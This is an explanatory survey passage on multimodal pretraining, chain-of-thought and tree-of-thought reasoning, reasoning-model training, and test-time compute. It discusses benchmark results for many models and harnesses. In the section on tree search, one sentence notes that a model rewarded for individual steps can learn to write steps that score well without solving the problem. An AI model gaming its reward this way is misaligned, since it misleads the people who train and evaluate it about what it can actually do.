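Tong and colleagues made this comparison at 10²¹ operations. With dense networks, the model that also learned from images had a perplexity of 13.3 on web text, compared with 13.6 for the model trained only on text. With mixture-of-experts networks, perplexity was 12.3 with images and 12.0 without. Images therefore lowered the error L by 0.022 in the dense networks and raised it by 0.025 in the mixture-of-experts networks. These small differences in opposite directions suggest that images made little difference to text prediction.

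Tong and colleagues got a similar result with more data. Models trained on 520 billion tokens of text plus 520 billion tokens of other material predicted web text about as well as a model trained on the text alone. Adding raw video gave slightly better predictions than text alone, and adding captioned images gave the worst. The team attributes the captioned-image result to the captions, which differ from normal prose, rather than to the images. All the mixtures did somewhat worse than text alone on a second collection of text that was less like the training data.

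Language helped vision much more clearly. A dense network trained on both scored 0.622 on a test of whether generated images match detailed descriptions, compared with 0.598 for a network trained only to produce images from captions. In a separate experiment, models trained on 20 billion tokens of questions about pictures and 80 billion tokens of other data answered more accurately than a model trained on 100 billion tokens of such questions. This was true even when the other data was plain text. Some of this is expected, because a model has to understand a description before it can draw it. The results support the idea that vision benefits from language, but they don't show that language is enough. After the same final visual training, models pretrained on both images and text beat models pretrained only on text.

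Wu and colleagues looked at test scores. They gave 16 tests in words to models trained on the same text, with or without captioned images and illustrated documents. The largest models scored as follows:

| Test (in words only) | Text alone | Text and images |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 16 tests | 44.8% | 46.0% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 48.8% | 52.4% |
| Harder mathematics (MATH) | 26.7% | 26.3% |
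| Programming (HumanEval+) | 20.7% | 21.3% |
| Mixed reasoning (BBH) | 45.0% | 40.8% |
| Spatial reasoning (SpatialEval) | 36.0% | 41.4% |

The average barely changed, and the model with images used about 30% more training computation because it saw the same text plus the images. Wu and colleagues emphasise the gain in spatial reasoning on text-only questions about mazes and maps. They report that this gain grows with model size, as one would expect if models learn something about space from images that text conveys poorly.

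The size of the spatial gain is uncertain. The text-only model scored 40.3% shortly before the end of training and then fell to 36.0%, so much of the final difference of 5.5 points could be noise. The advantage was 4.0 points when both models had 25 billion tokens of training left. The gain is also not evidence for learning by predicting sensory data, because Wu and colleagues calculated the training error only on text. Their models learned to predict words with the help of pictures but never had to predict the pictures.

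Chalmers notes that OpenAI tested GPT-4 with and without image training on exams such as those for law school, and that the scores were usually equal or very close. He expected this, because a powerful enough language model given all the information in the images as text should do just as well on questions in words. But putting all that information into text would be hard in practice. The small picture in the earlier example becomes 196 patches, but writing it out in full takes 150,528 numbers, one for each colour value of each pixel. A caption is far shorter because it leaves out nearly all the information in the picture.

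The controlled experiments are small by current standards. Wu and colleagues' largest model used 3 billion parameters per token, and most of Tong and colleagues' models used about 1.5 billion. LeCun puts the training text of a typical language model at 30 trillion tokens, 120 times what Wu and colleagues used. Both groups could have missed a benefit that appears only in larger models. A larger model trained on far more text might also learn about space from words alone, which would shrink the spatial advantage.

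### What would a superintelligence have to be able to do?

Text lacks much of the data needed for physical skill. Someone who picks up an egg continuously adjusts the force in each finger, but couldn't write those forces down. If superintelligence must include surpassing the best surgeons and gymnasts with a body of its own, it will need sensory data, though these could come from a simulator. Training on text may still give it a head start. Chalmers mentions evidence that models trained only on text adapt to controlling a body with surprisingly little extra training.

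Bostrom's definition requires a superintelligence to exceed people in virtually all cognitive domains. These include reading an X-ray and judging a stranger's mood from their face, though not clearly gymnastics. A superintelligence in his sense would therefore need to interpret images and sound. It is less clear whether it would need to learn from huge amounts of them. Han and colleagues' results suggest that a fairly short visual stage could build on reasoning learned from text. However, perception depended more on visual training than reasoning did, and exceeding the best radiologists takes excellent perception.

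LeCun makes the strongest case that sensory data is necessary. In an interview reported by the Chinese technology site IT之家, he said that training on text alone would never produce human-level AI, because systems have to understand the real world. As of 2026, he accepts that language models work well in symbolic domains such as mathematics and programming, where one reasons about the symbols themselves. His objection concerns continuous domains, such as the motion of a robot arm or the flow of a liquid, where the data are noisy and have no natural set of discrete symbols.

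This distinction fits much of the evidence. Wu and colleagues found that images helped most clearly in spatial reasoning and hardly at all in harder mathematics or programming, and AI systems' recent mathematical results suggest that symbolic work can achieve a lot. The distinction also means that LeCun's argument doesn't rule out a system that far exceeds people at mathematics, software and planning on paper without much sensory training. He would say that such a system lacked human-level intelligence, because a child can do things that it can't. Someone worried about what the system might invent could reasonably give that less weight.

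Science is harder to classify, because it uses symbols to describe continuous things. A chemist's instruments already produce numbers, which a model can read as text, so experimental research doesn't obviously require vision. But Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind argues, in a paper described by IT之家, that language models lack the creative leaps of human genius. He proposes letting AI systems run embodied simulations in virtual environments, so that they develop physical intuition before they derive formulas or write code. If he is right, sensory experience matters even for theoretical work, more as a source of ideas than of facts.

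The existing experiments can't settle whether superintelligence needs sensory data, because they test small models on questions with known answers. A better test would be to train two models at the largest current scale, one with images and video and one without, and compare the quality of their original research. Companies have little reason to pay for that, since their customers want models that can process images.

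## How do chain-of-thought and tree-of-thought work?

Early language models could write short programs but often couldn't predict what the same programs would output. GPT-3 also struggled to add numbers of more than three digits. In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) attribute these failures partly to the fixed amount of computation in a single pass. They therefore let models write intermediate results in a "scratchpad" before answering.

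### From scratchpads to chain-of-thought

To teach a model to add 29 and 57, Nye and colleagues gave it training examples with the school method written out:

1. Start with 29 + 57 and a carry of 0.
2. Add 9 and 7. Write 6 and carry 1.
3. Add 2, 5 and the carried 1. Write 8 and carry 0.
4. The answer is 86.

The model learned to write the lines of a scratchpad through ordinary next-token prediction. Each line is easy to work out from the one before. Nye and colleagues trained models on numbers of up to eight digits, then tested them on numbers of nine and ten digits. Models trained without a scratchpad failed completely on the longer numbers, while models trained with one improved steadily as they got larger.

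A scratchpad gives the model more time and also stores results. The model can look back at a written digit instead of keeping it in its internal activity. Writing the digit down also keeps it exact, whereas an internal value may be slightly off, and small errors can build up over many steps. But a model has to learn how to use a scratchpad. With only 374 ordinary programming problems to learn from, a model that traced each program line by line predicted 5% of the outputs correctly, compared with 10% for one that answered directly.

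Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) found in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* that large models could reason step by step without extra training. They put a few worked examples in the prompt, usually eight. In one, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3, and the solution explains that 2 cans of 3 are 6 balls and 5 + 6 = 11. The model was then asked how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 and buys 6 more. It wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9. When the example gave only the answer, the model incorrectly replied 27.

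Two control experiments help explain why this works. In one, the model wrote a row of dots instead of the steps, and did about as well as when it answered directly. In the other, it wrote the steps after the answer, which didn't help either. If the steps had merely reminded the model of relevant facts, examples with the steps at the end should have helped too. The benefit seems to come from using the result of one step in the next.

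In 2022, chain-of-thought helped only models with around 100 billion parameters or more, and smaller ones wrote fluent but illogical steps. That threshold has since fallen. Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, found large gains in mathematics with models of 7 to 32 billion parameters.

Each step in a chain of thought depends on the earlier ones, so a single mistake can make the final answer wrong. Wei and colleagues read 50 chains that had led a model to wrong answers and found that 46% were almost correct, with only a minor mistake such as an arithmetic error or one missing step.

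### Taking a vote

One remedy is to generate many chains and take the most common final answer. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) sampled 40 chains for each question, choosing tokens with some randomness so that the chains differed. This raised the score of Google's PaLM model on a test of school mathematics from 56.5% to 74.4%.

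*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that voting can work even when most chains are wrong, because wrong answers tend to differ. Suppose 30% of chains reach the right answer and the other 70% are spread evenly over ten wrong ones. Out of 40 chains, the right answer gets about 12 votes and each wrong answer about 3. But if 40% of the chains make the same mistake, that mistake gets about 16 votes, and sampling more chains makes it even more likely to win.

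Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each chain by the probability the model assigned to it. This did no better than a simple vote, because the model gave correct and incorrect chains about the same probability, so its probabilities were of little use for verifying them.

Simple voting also requires short answers that software can compare, whereas forty correct proofs of a theorem might all be worded differently. Later versions extend the method to summaries and open-ended questions, according to *LLM Post-Training* (2025). The chains are still independent, so the model can't combine a good beginning from one with a good ending from another.

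### The tree-of-thought algorithm

*Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that neither a scratchpad nor a chain of thought keeps a set of alternative partial solutions. In *Tree of Thoughts*, Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023) designed a method that does. They call each intermediate step a thought, which should be small enough for the model to produce several different versions and large enough for the model to judge whether it is promising. A thought is a word in a crossword, an equation in a number puzzle, and a short plan in a writing task.

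A partial solution consists of the problem x and the thoughts so far:

s = [x, z₁, …, zᵢ]

The model can propose the next thought in two ways. When there are many possibilities, as with a plan for an essay, researchers run the same prompt several times and get different results. When there are few, as with the next equation in a puzzle, they ask for a list in a single prompt so that the model doesn't repeat itself.

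The same model then scores the partial solutions. It can briefly try continuing each one and then rate it separately, for example as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". If separate ratings are too hard, as when judging whether a passage is coherent, the model can compare several partial solutions and vote for the best. *Generating Chain-of-Thoughts with a Pairwise-Comparison Approach* (2024) instead has the model compare them two at a time.

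Ordinary search software uses these scores to decide what the model should work on next. Breadth-first search develops several partial solutions side by side:

1. Start with a list that contains only the problem.
2. For each partial solution on the list, have the model propose up to k next thoughts. Each proposal makes a new, longer partial solution.
3. Have the model score all of the new partial solutions.
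4. Keep the b best ones and discard the rest.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the solutions are T thoughts long, then have the model write an answer from the best one.

Depth-first search follows one line until it fails, and then goes back:

1. Have the model propose next thoughts for the current partial solution, and sort them with the most promising first.
2. Score the first. If the score is no higher than a set threshold, discard that thought and everything that might have followed from it.
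3. If the score is above the threshold, add the thought to the partial solution and return to step 1.
4. When no proposals are left, go back to the previous partial solution and try its next proposal.
5. Whenever a solution reaches the full length, record its answer.

Yao and colleagues used breadth-first search for tasks of up to three steps, keeping at most five partial solutions at each step. For small crosswords, which take up to ten steps, they used depth-first search and stopped after 100 moves. If breadth-first search generates only one candidate at each step and keeps it, the result is a single chain.

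### One Game of 24

In the Game of 24, the player must combine four numbers into an expression that equals 24, using each number exactly once and only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. One of Yao and colleagues' examples starts with 4, 9, 10 and 13. Each thought is an equation that replaces two numbers with one, so every solution has three thoughts. Here are four of the possible first thoughts, chosen for illustration:

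| First thought | Numbers left | Can they still make 24? |
|---|---|---|
| 13 − 9 = 4 | 4, 4, 10 | Yes |
| 10 − 4 = 6 | 6, 9, 13 | Yes |
| 4 + 9 = 13 | 10, 13, 13 | No |
| 9 × 13 = 117 | 4, 10, 117 | No |

The model scores each set of remaining numbers three times. It can easily reject the last set, because 117 is too large. The third is harder to reject, since 10, 13 and 13 look reasonable. With b = 5, the search could keep all four sets, so one mistaken "maybe" would do little harm as long as the search also kept a good set.

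From 4, 4 and 10, the model might next propose 10 − 4 = 6, which leaves 4 and 6, or 4 + 4 = 8, which leaves 8 and 10. The first pair gives 4 × 6 = 24, and the second pair can't make 24. The model then writes the whole solution as (13 − 9) × (10 − 4) = 24.

A chain that began with 4 + 9 would fail no matter what steps followed. Yao and colleagues found that about 60% of GPT-4's chains failed this way at the first equation.

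The test used 100 fairly hard puzzles. To get the table's token counts for one direct answer and one chain, I divided the counts reported for 100 attempts by 100.

| Method (with GPT-4) | Puzzles solved | Tokens written per puzzle | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| One direct answer | 7.3% | about 18 | about $0.001 |
| One chain-of-thought | 4.0% | about 67 | about $0.005 |
| Most common answer of 100 chains | 9.0% | not reported | not reported |
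| Any of 100 direct answers correct | 33% | 1,800 | $0.13 |
| Any of 100 chains correct | 49% | 6,700 | $0.47 |
| Tree-of-thought, b = 1 | 45% | not reported | not reported |
| Tree-of-thought, b = 5 | 74% | 5,500 | $0.74 |

Chain-of-thought did worse than answering directly. The arithmetic in this game is easy, and the hard part is choosing which numbers to combine. Writing out the steps doesn't help with that choice if the model commits to the first combination it writes.

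Tree-of-thought generated about 80 times as many tokens as a single chain, so the fairest comparison is with 100 chains. The 49% for those chains assumes a perfect checker that picks out any correct answer. Tree-of-thought relied only on GPT-4's own judgement, yet it solved about 50% more puzzles while generating fewer tokens. Its dollar cost was higher, but that cost is about twice what the reported token counts imply at the other methods' prices, so at least one of the figures for tree-of-thought is probably wrong. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) puts the search at about 70 partial solutions per puzzle, with four calls to the model for each, or about 280 calls in total.

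The game is also a small search problem. There are at most 36 × 18 × 6 = 3,888 ways to combine the numbers, and a simple program could try them all in a fraction of a second. The experiment shows that a language model can guide its own search, but not that the same method would work when the number of possibilities is enormous. More recent methods search more efficiently. *Caterpillar of Thoughts* (2026) reports solving 81% of puzzles with 15,300 tokens, fewer than tree-of-thought needed in the paper's own comparison.

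### Why checking each step helps

A simple calculation shows why it can be better to check steps than whole solutions. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a problem takes 10 steps and that the model gets each one right with probability 0.8, independently of the others. A single chain then succeeds with probability

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 11%

If the model writes three chains, the probability that at least one of them is correct is

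1 − (1 − 0.107)³ ≈ 29%

Now suppose that the model proposes three candidates for each step and a perfect checker picks a correct one whenever there is one. A step fails only if all three candidates are wrong, so the probability of solving the problem is

(1 − 0.2³)¹⁰ = 0.992¹⁰ ≈ 92%

Both methods write 30 steps. The second does far better because a mistake ruins only one candidate instead of a whole chain.

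Real checkers make mistakes. Suppose the checker judges each candidate correctly 90% of the time, whether the candidate is right or wrong. The software chooses at random among the candidates the checker accepts, or among all three if it accepts none. The chosen step is then correct about 96% of the time, and ten such steps are all correct only 67% of the time.

| Accuracy of the checker | Chance of solving the 10-step problem |
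|---|---|
| 100% | 92% |
| 90% | 67% |
| 80% | 47% |
| 70% | 31% |
| 50% (guessing) | 11% |

With a checker that is right 70% of the time, checking every step is barely better than writing three whole chains and recognising a correct one. Proposing more candidates could bring the success rate arbitrarily close to 100% with a perfect checker, but no higher than about 76% with the 90% checker, because some of the accepted steps would still be wrong. These figures are optimistic because they assume that errors are independent. A model that makes a mistake because it misunderstands something may well make the same mistake when it checks the step.

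In Yao and colleagues' crossword tests, GPT-4 sometimes rejected a correct entry because it didn't recognise a rare word, such as "agend", an obsolete form of "agendum". The search then abandoned a line that would have led to the solution. When the researchers switched off this pruning, the search found the full solution to three puzzles it had missed, but it did worse overall.

In the Game of 24, proposing steps was harder than checking them. The success rate was 74% when GPT-4 did both. It fell to 64% when the weaker GPT-3.5 did the checking, and to 31% when GPT-3.5 proposed the steps and GPT-4 checked them. A checker can fairly easily see that three small numbers can't make 24. Judging whether an approach to an open research problem is promising is much harder, and the checker may well be the weak point there.

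### Why writing out steps adds computing power

Voting and search help a model make better use of what it can already do. Writing out steps can also let it solve problems it could not solve in a single pass.

Yudkowsky pointed out that a single pass through a network has only as many serial steps as the network has layers. Making the network wider lets it do more in parallel but doesn't add serial steps.

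When the model writes a token, the result of its last layer becomes part of the input to its first layer, so the next pass can start from there. In a network with 100 layers, writing 1,000 tokens therefore allows a sequence of about 100,000 dependent layers. This also helps explain why a row of dots didn't work for Wei and colleagues. A dot is the same whatever the last layer has computed, so it carries no result back to the first layer.

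*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys how computer scientists have made this idea precise by comparing transformers with circuits. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve if their size grows no faster than a polynomial in the input length n, such as n² or n³. These circuits can use the usual logic gates and gates that take a majority vote. Under realistic assumptions about numerical precision, a transformer that answers in a single pass can solve only problems in TC⁰.

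Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, applied this to two kinds of school mathematics, evaluating arithmetic expressions and solving systems of linear equations. They proved that no transformer with a fixed number of layers and at most polynomial width can answer all such problems directly. For any such network, there is some length at which it fails. But if the network may write out its work, five layers of fixed width are enough for arithmetic expressions of any length, and four layers are enough for equations. For example, it can reduce an expression by one operation at a time:

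2 × (3 + 4) − 5 → 2 × 7 − 5 → 14 − 5 → 9

The proof that direct answers must fail assumes that the class TC⁰ is smaller than the class NC¹, which nearly all specialists believe but nobody has proved. It also assumes that the precision of the network's numbers grows only logarithmically with input length. Feng and colleagues kept the set of numbers finite by using arithmetic that wraps around at a prime number, like the hours on a clock. In their experiments, small transformers mostly scored below 60% when they had to answer directly, but they learned to write out correct solutions and could often handle problems longer than those in their training data.

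The amount of writing matters too. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out what different numbers of steps make possible for an input of n tokens:

| Written steps | What a transformer can do |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Little more, and perhaps nothing useful |
| About n | Follow any process with a fixed number of states, such as which of five cups hides a ball after a long series of swaps |
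| About n² | Work out whether a network of one-way streets connects two places |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

These abilities also depend on assumptions. Merrill and Sabharwal idealise attention, which a transformer uses to select earlier tokens, so that it gives equal weight to the tokens it selects and none to the rest. They also slightly change how the network rescales its numbers and prevent each position from attending to itself. The limits on what the network can do hold with or without these changes. But the result that a transformer can solve more problems step by step than in a single pass again depends on unproven conjectures about complexity classes.

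Both papers describe what a network could do with ideal parameters, but they don't prove that training would find them. Merrill and Sabharwal also note that running a large model for a polynomial number of passes may take far too much computation to be practical. The theorems don't give the input length at which a particular model will fail. Kurtulush examined a related theorem that doesn't rely on an unproven conjecture and calculated that, for the models he tested, it applies only to prompts of more than 10 to the power of 10³⁴ tokens.

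Theory can't fully explain why chain-of-thought helps so much on ordinary questions. The school problems in Kurtulush's study take two to eight steps, and the smallest of his models has 28 layers. Even if each step needs several layers, that model might be deep enough to solve many of the problems in a single pass. It may do poorly when it answers directly because it didn't learn to use its layers that way during training.

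### Can a wider model avoid the extra steps?

In *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) argue that some important problems need more steps in sequence, which more parallel computation can't replace. They use Sudoku as an example. Many people could fill in different squares of an easy puzzle at the same time, but in a hard one each square may depend on the one before, so extra people don't help much.

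Liu and colleagues call a problem inherently serial if no circuit of polynomial size can solve it with a depth that grows only as a power of log n. They hypothesize that such problems include predicting the motion of many interacting bodies, making long series of decisions, and answering mathematical questions. A shallow network can sometimes imitate a deeper one by being wider, but its width generally has to grow exponentially, and it would then also need exponentially more training data.

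Critics of sensory scaling could use this explanation to argue that a larger model trained on more video might still fail at some problems when it answers in a single pass. Better training could improve the model's parameters but would not add layers. A developer could add layers or run the same layers repeatedly, which would let the model perform more serial steps without writing them out.

The hypothesis also applies to video prediction. A model that tracks the position and speed of every object can easily compute the next frame. If it loses track of an object behind a screen, it may have to replay every collision since the object was last visible. Liu and colleagues suggest that training on the next frame alone doesn't encourage models to keep track of hidden objects, which may help explain why generated videos break the laws of physics.

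They also studied diffusion, which many image and video generators use to turn noise into a picture over many rounds. They proved that if a diffusion model's network is limited to TC⁰, the whole model is too, even with infinitely many rounds run one after another. This complicates Wiedemer and colleagues' idea that a generated video is a "chain-of-frames". If a model refines all the frames together, it doesn't compute them in the order a viewer sees them. However, the theorem covers outputs of fixed complexity, so it may not apply to a model that generates longer videos for harder problems.

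Liu and colleagues acknowledge two larger gaps. A problem can be inherently serial in the worst case even though most everyday examples have shortcuts, and an approximate answer computed in parallel may be good enough. For example, a goalkeeper can catch a ball without simulating every molecule of air. Other problems are hard because there are exponentially many possibilities to try, and a longer chain alone isn't enough for these either. A good search helps more, if a checker can recognise a solution.

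### How reasoning models learn long chains

Early chain-of-thought imitated the worked examples in a prompt. Reasoning models instead learn from their own attempts. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, described one way of doing this in the technical report on its R1 model, published in January 2025:

1. Give the model a problem with an answer that software can check, such as a sum or a programming task.
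2. Sample a group of chains, each ending in an answer.
3. Give each chain a reward, for example 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't.
4. Compare each reward with the average for the group.
5. Adjust the parameters so that the tokens in above-average chains become more likely and those in below-average chains become less likely.
6. Repeat with many other problems.

The comparison in step 4 gives each chain a score, called its advantage:

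Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of r) / standard deviation of r

If 4 of 16 chains are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct chain gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all 16 are correct or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the comparison. The best training problems are therefore those the model solves some of the time.

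During DeepSeek's training, the chains grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and the model increasingly went back to check its work or try another approach, although this procedure doesn't reward length or tell the model how to reason. Such habits become more common because chains that contain them more often end in a correct answer. For the released version of R1, DeepSeek first trained the model on a small set of readable long chains, because a version trained by reinforcement learning alone sometimes mixed languages and was hard to follow.

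The model may already have some of these abilities before this stage. Liu and colleagues cite evidence that language models learn both quick rules of thumb and slower, more general procedures during pretraining, and fall back on the quick ones when they have too little room to write. On that view, reinforcement learning partly teaches the model when to use the slower ones.

### What happened to tree search?

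DeepSeek also tried to train its model with an explicit tree search like AlphaGo's, and listed this among its unsuccessful attempts. A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, but a language model chooses each token from a list of more than 100,000, and a solution may run to thousands of tokens. DeepSeek therefore limited how far the search could extend each branch, which made the search more likely to settle for a mediocre solution. The search also depended on a second model to score partial solutions. DeepSeek found that model hard to train well, and unreliable scores cancel much of the benefit of searching, as in the earlier illustration.

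DeepSeek had a similar problem when it tried to reward individual steps. It is hard to define what counts as a step in general reasoning and to tell whether one is correct. A model can also learn to write steps that score well without solving the problem. A final answer in mathematics is much easier to check.

DeepSeek reported that tree search could still improve answers when guided by an already trained scoring model. However, DeepSeek could not get its language model to keep improving by learning from its own searches.

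A long chain of thought can also contain a search. A reasoning model may try one approach, write that it has reached a contradiction, and return to an earlier point. This is much like depth-first search, except that the abandoned branches remain in the text and the model itself controls when to turn back. No separate software has to divide the work into thoughts or score them, but the model has to explore branches one at a time, while a tree of thought can explore several at once.

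This kind of training still requires parallel sampling, because the model learns by comparing many chains for the same problem. Some products also use parallel sampling when they answer. Google's Deep Think mode, introduced in 2025, explores several lines of thought in parallel and then revises or combines them. This can be faster than writing one very long chain, but each additional line requires more computation.

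Explicit search works best with a reliable way to score progress. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system for mathematics, searches over the steps of formal proofs, and software called Lean checks whether each step is valid. V-JEPA 2 scores possible robot movements using its own predictions, which is less reliable, but the robot can correct some errors after each movement.

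## How much has deliberation added, and on which tasks?

The simplest way to measure what deliberation adds is to test a model on the same questions with and without intermediate steps. In 2022, Wei and colleagues did this with Google's PaLM on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. PaLM solved 17.9% when the examples in its prompt gave only the answers, and 56.9% when they also showed the steps. On a test of common-sense questions, the same change raised its score only from 78.1% to 79.9%.

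Reinforcement learning later brought another large jump in mathematics. According to DeepSeek's report on R1, training by reinforcement learning alone raised R1-Zero's average score on the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong American high-school students, from 15.6% to 71.0%. The test has only 30 problems, so this is a rise from about 5 correct answers to about 21. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised the score to 86.7%. The base model could also write out steps, so the gain from training shows how much better the model became at reasoning in steps, rather than the effect of having steps at all.

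Reasoning chains have since become much longer. PaLM's were a few sentences long, whereas OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol wrote about 15,000 tokens per task on a broad index of tests at its highest reasoning setting (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

### One model at several reasoning settings

Many reasoning models have a setting, often from "low" to "max", that controls how much they think before they answer. ARC Prize, an organisation that runs puzzle benchmarks, publishes scores for the same model at different settings. Each puzzle in its first two benchmarks, ARC-AGI-1 and the harder ARC-AGI-2, shows about three pairs of small coloured grids. The model has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid and get every cell right.

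The figures for Claude Opus 4.8 come from ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*. Those for its successor come from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), which gives no costs.

| Model and test | Setting | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, ARC-AGI-2 | Low | 62.2% | $1.68 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, ARC-AGI-2 | Medium | 71.7% | $2.39 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, ARC-AGI-2 | High | 72.1% | $2.74 |
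| Claude Opus 5, ARC-AGI-2 | High | 88.3% | – |
| Claude Opus 5, ARC-AGI-2 | Max | 90.4% | – |
| Claude Opus 5, ARC-AGI-1 | High | 97.5% | – |
| Claude Opus 5, ARC-AGI-1 | Max | 97.5% | – |

For Opus 4.8, going from low to medium cost 71 cents more per task and solved about 9 more tasks per hundred, or roughly $7.50 for each additional solution. Going from medium to high cost another 35 cents per task and solved 0.4 more tasks per hundred, or about $85 for each additional solution. A gain that small could be due to chance.

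More thinking doesn't help on every puzzle either. On the 120 public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, Opus 5 solved seven at max that it missed at high, but the reverse was true of some others. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* says that scores typically level off as thinking time increases.

The gains from more reasoning may level off early on professional work too. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks from 55 fields, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 by 13.1 points, and by 11.4 points at medium reasoning. Dropping to medium lowered Sol's score by only 1.7 points. But these are OpenAI's figures for its own model, and they don't show how Sol would do with no reasoning.

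### What happens when the setting is "none"?

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* covers the full range of reasoning, from none to the maximum. ARC-AGI-3 consists of turn-based games with no instructions, so a player has to work out the controls and how to win by playing. ARC Prize tested Astra with two harnesses (software that connects a model to its task). The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. The costs are for a whole run, not a single game.

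| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% ($49,791) | 96.7% ($23,457) |
| Low | 17.5% ($38,166) | 98.0% ($21,298) |
| Medium | 38.6% ($48,090) | 98.4% ($19,285) |
| High | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) |
| Extra high | 59.3% ($37,317) | 98.4% ($18,147) |
| Max | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) |

With the Standard harness, increasing reasoning from none to max raised the score by 27.5 points and nearly halved the cost. Thinking more before each move probably saves money by avoiding wasted moves, each of which requires another call to the model. But a little reasoning was worse than none, and ARC Prize doesn't explain why.

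With the Provider Adapter harness, the reasoning setting barely changed the score, partly because scores were already near the maximum. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* concludes that the harness mattered more than the reasoning setting, since Astra with reasoning set to none in the Provider Adapter beat Astra at max in the Standard harness by 34 points.

These results don't mean that Astra could do without deliberation. Even at "none", the model plays over many turns, sees the result of each move and can use what it has already worked out, which is very different from answering in a single pass. Astra's notes in the Standard harness were also a kind of written reasoning. ARC Prize found that they recorded object positions, game rules and unfinished plans in a compact notation that the model made up as it played.

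Keeping earlier reasoning made a large difference for GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that Astra replaced. Sol scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 in the official harness, which threw away its reasoning after each action, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* reports that keeping the reasoning and condensing old context roughly tripled Sol's score in the company's own test. Sol also thought less per action, presumably because it didn't have to work out the same things again. ARC Prize replied that it uses one standard set-up for official scores so that companies can be compared fairly.

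We can no longer learn much from ARC-AGI-3 about the value of extra thinking for the strongest models, because they score at or near 100%. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7% in November 2026.

### Different ways to spend the computation

A higher reasoning setting mostly makes one chain of reasoning longer, but the same computation could be used for several chains or for a search. Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025) compared such strategies on eight open models in *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, generating more than 30 billion tokens. They used problems from the AIME, a mathematics competition, and from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

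One strategy was to take a vote among eight chains. Another was to stop as soon as the first chains finished, on the theory that shorter reasoning is more often right. They also tried beam search, which develops several partial answers at once and keeps those to which the model gives the highest probability. These are the scores of four of the models on the 2024 AIME:

| Model | Vote among 8 chains | First to finish | Beam search |
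|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 83.3% | 86.7% | 70.0% |
| QwQ-32B | 83.3% | 80.0% | 76.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 90.0% | 40.0% | 83.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 83.3% | 83.3% | 33.3% |

No strategy was best for every model, although voting was the most reliable. Each of the 30 problems is worth 3.3 points, so many of the differences amount to only one or two problems. The two worst results are too large to dismiss, since stopping early and beam search each made one of the Qwen models solve 15 fewer problems.

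Widening the beam, which uses more computation, either made no difference or lowered scores. This fits Wang and colleagues' earlier finding that models assign about the same probability to correct and incorrect chains. If probability is a poor guide to correctness, a search that relies on it will often keep the wrong partial answers. Agarwal and colleagues didn't test tree-of-thought, in which the model explicitly judges each partial solution, so their results don't show that every kind of search fails.

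Agarwal and colleagues also compared short and long chains on the same problems. On easy problems, all eight models were right more often when their chains were short. On hard ones, Qwen3-32B was right 45% of the time with long chains and 22% with short ones, but DeepSeek R1 was right 48% of the time with long chains and 61% with short ones. The researchers think this difference between the models comes from how developers did the reinforcement learning. The comparison doesn't prove that length itself causes mistakes, since a model that has gone wrong may keep writing because it can't find an answer.

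Moghe and Chin (2026), in *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1*, got much larger gains from one model by dividing the work into stages. They used DeepSeek V3.2 with its thinking mode switched off and gave it 400 public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. Their basic pipeline works like this:

1. Five copies of the model study the example grids separately and describe the pattern in words.
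2. Another copy reads all five descriptions and writes a program to carry out the rule.
3. Software runs the program on the example grids, where the right answers are known.
4. If the program fails, the model sees what went wrong and can revise it.
5. After several attempts at a program, the software submits the two most promising answers.

In a more elaborate version, the model can also ask for new descriptions when its current idea isn't working.

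| Method (same model throughout) | Puzzles solved | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| One direct answer | 15.5% | – |
| Chain-of-thought | 30.0% | – |
| Pipeline | 57.5% | $0.25 |
| Pipeline that can look for new patterns | 67.25% | $0.62 |

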